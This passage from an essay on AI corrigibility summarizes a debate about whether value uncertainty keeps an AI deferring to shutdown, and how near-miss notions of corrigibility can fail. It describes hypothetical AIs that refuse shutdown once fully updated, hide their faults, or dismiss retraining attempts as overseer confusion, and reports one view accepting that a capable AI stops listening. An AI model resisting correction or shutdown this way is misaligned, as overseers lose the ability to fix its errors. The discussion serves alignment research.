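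Russell answered that the example relies on a strange prior, because the AI can become sure of a terrible goal only if its designers gave zero probability to everything except paperclips and staples. He also pointed out that continuing to observe may do harm, for example by using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, in which case the AI should ask permission for that too. The post concluded that Yudkowsky is right if the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct, and that Russell is right otherwise.

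Ivan Vendrov defended Russell's approach along similar lines. In MIRI's original example, the AI gives zero probability to the true human utility function. Vendrov argued that this is a separate problem, because everyone who favours the approach agrees that the truth must have positive probability. Once it does, an AI that refuses to shut down is either right to refuse or mistaken about the consequences, and more capable AIs should make fewer such mistakes. He accepted that the approach could still fail, because a suitable prior may be too hard to build and competition may favour AIs that act effectively over AIs with accurate beliefs. A commenter objected that the AI's rule for learning values partly determines what it counts as a mistake, so an AI with a bad rule would not be making a mistake by its own standards, however capable it became.

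Christiano's reply was more sympathetic to MIRI. He agreed that uncertainty about values does not by itself keep an AI corrigible once it has all the evidence, and that somebody still has to write down a learning procedure that gives the right answer in the limit. In his view, the researchers who press the objection already expect the prior to be misspecified, or human values to be unidentifiable from the available data. They wanted corrigibility to get around that difficulty, and the objection shows that uncertainty does not do so. But he thought an AI could plausibly learn corrigibility itself well enough that fully updated deference would not be a big problem.

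Vendrov is right that fully updated deference does harm when the truth is excluded or unidentifiable, but this is little reassurance if exclusion is likely. An AI whose set of possible goals includes the true one will stop deferring when it has little left to learn from people. If the set omits the true goal, the AI will also stop deferring, but with errors that its own updating could never have removed.

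Christiano's last point implies that the problem is less serious for an AI whose goal is corrigibility itself. If such an AI has learned that it should turn off when its overseers tell it to, it will turn off more reliably as it becomes more certain. An AI that defers only to learn something else stops deferring once it has fully updated.

### How near is near enough?

Even if the AI never reaches the intended concept, the nearest one it has may be good enough. In the 2022 exchange, Russell considered a prior that rules out the true utility function but includes one that differs by 0.1%, so an AI that maximized it would give people at least 99.9% of what they could have had. This would probably still be far better than people could do unaided. Yudkowsky replied that any learning rule anyone knows how to state will produce a utility function so far from human values that maximizing it would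 destroy everything people care about.

Russell's conclusion is true by definition, because he measures the 0.1% by how well things turn out. A notion that agrees with 99.9% of the overseers' verdicts need not lead to 99.9% of the value, because the verdicts are mostly about ordinary cases. The factory that learned the weight of its parts but misjudged the rate of dangerous faults had the same problem. Yudkowsky's claim is at least as hard to support, since it covers every rule that anyone knows how to state, and he did not derive it in the exchange.

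When an AI's notion of corrigibility is close to the intended one, the important question is whether overseers can still discover and repair the remaining error. Under notion A, the AI keeps quiet about its faults but obeys every order to stop or submit to retraining. This is a serious gap, but overseers who find a fault by other means can close it. Under another notion, the AI obeys unless its overseers are confused. This notion might differ from the intended one in only one case in a thousand, a hundredth as many as A, but it is much more dangerous. If the overseers tried to change the AI's view of when they are confused, it could classify that attempt as confusion and refuse.

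Dearnaley's position resembles this. He accepts that a very capable AI will eventually treat people only as a source of data, and will stop listening if they make too many unreasonable demands. He thinks this is all the corrigibility anyone could need, because by then the AI would understand human values at least as well as people could explain them. Gillen replied that the point of corrigibility is to keep an AI correctable even when its designers have made mistakes about its goals, and that the word was never meant to describe what Dearnaley accepts. Since two people who have thought carefully about corrigibility differ this much about what it requires, an AI that learns the concept from human writing could easily settle on a version its overseers would reject.

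Harms has also become more doubtful about the basin, partly because of conversations with Gillen. In 2025 Harms wrote that the metaphor hides a difficulty about distance. Two AIs may be close in that both behave almost corrigibly, even though turning one into the other would mean rebuilding it. Suppose neural networks could come close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it. Their overseers would seem to make steady progress until they could go no further without switching to a completely different kind of AI. In that case, no amount of retraining by the overseers would add the intended notion to the set.

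Harms offered this as a possibility, without evidence that neural networks are limited in this way. Harms now expects that, without a better theory of how minds work, developers will run out of faults they can see long before they have an AI that would stay corrigible under very different conditions. But Harms still considers corrigibility a better target than human values, because overseers might be able to recover from a near miss at corrigibility, while one at human values could be catastrophic.
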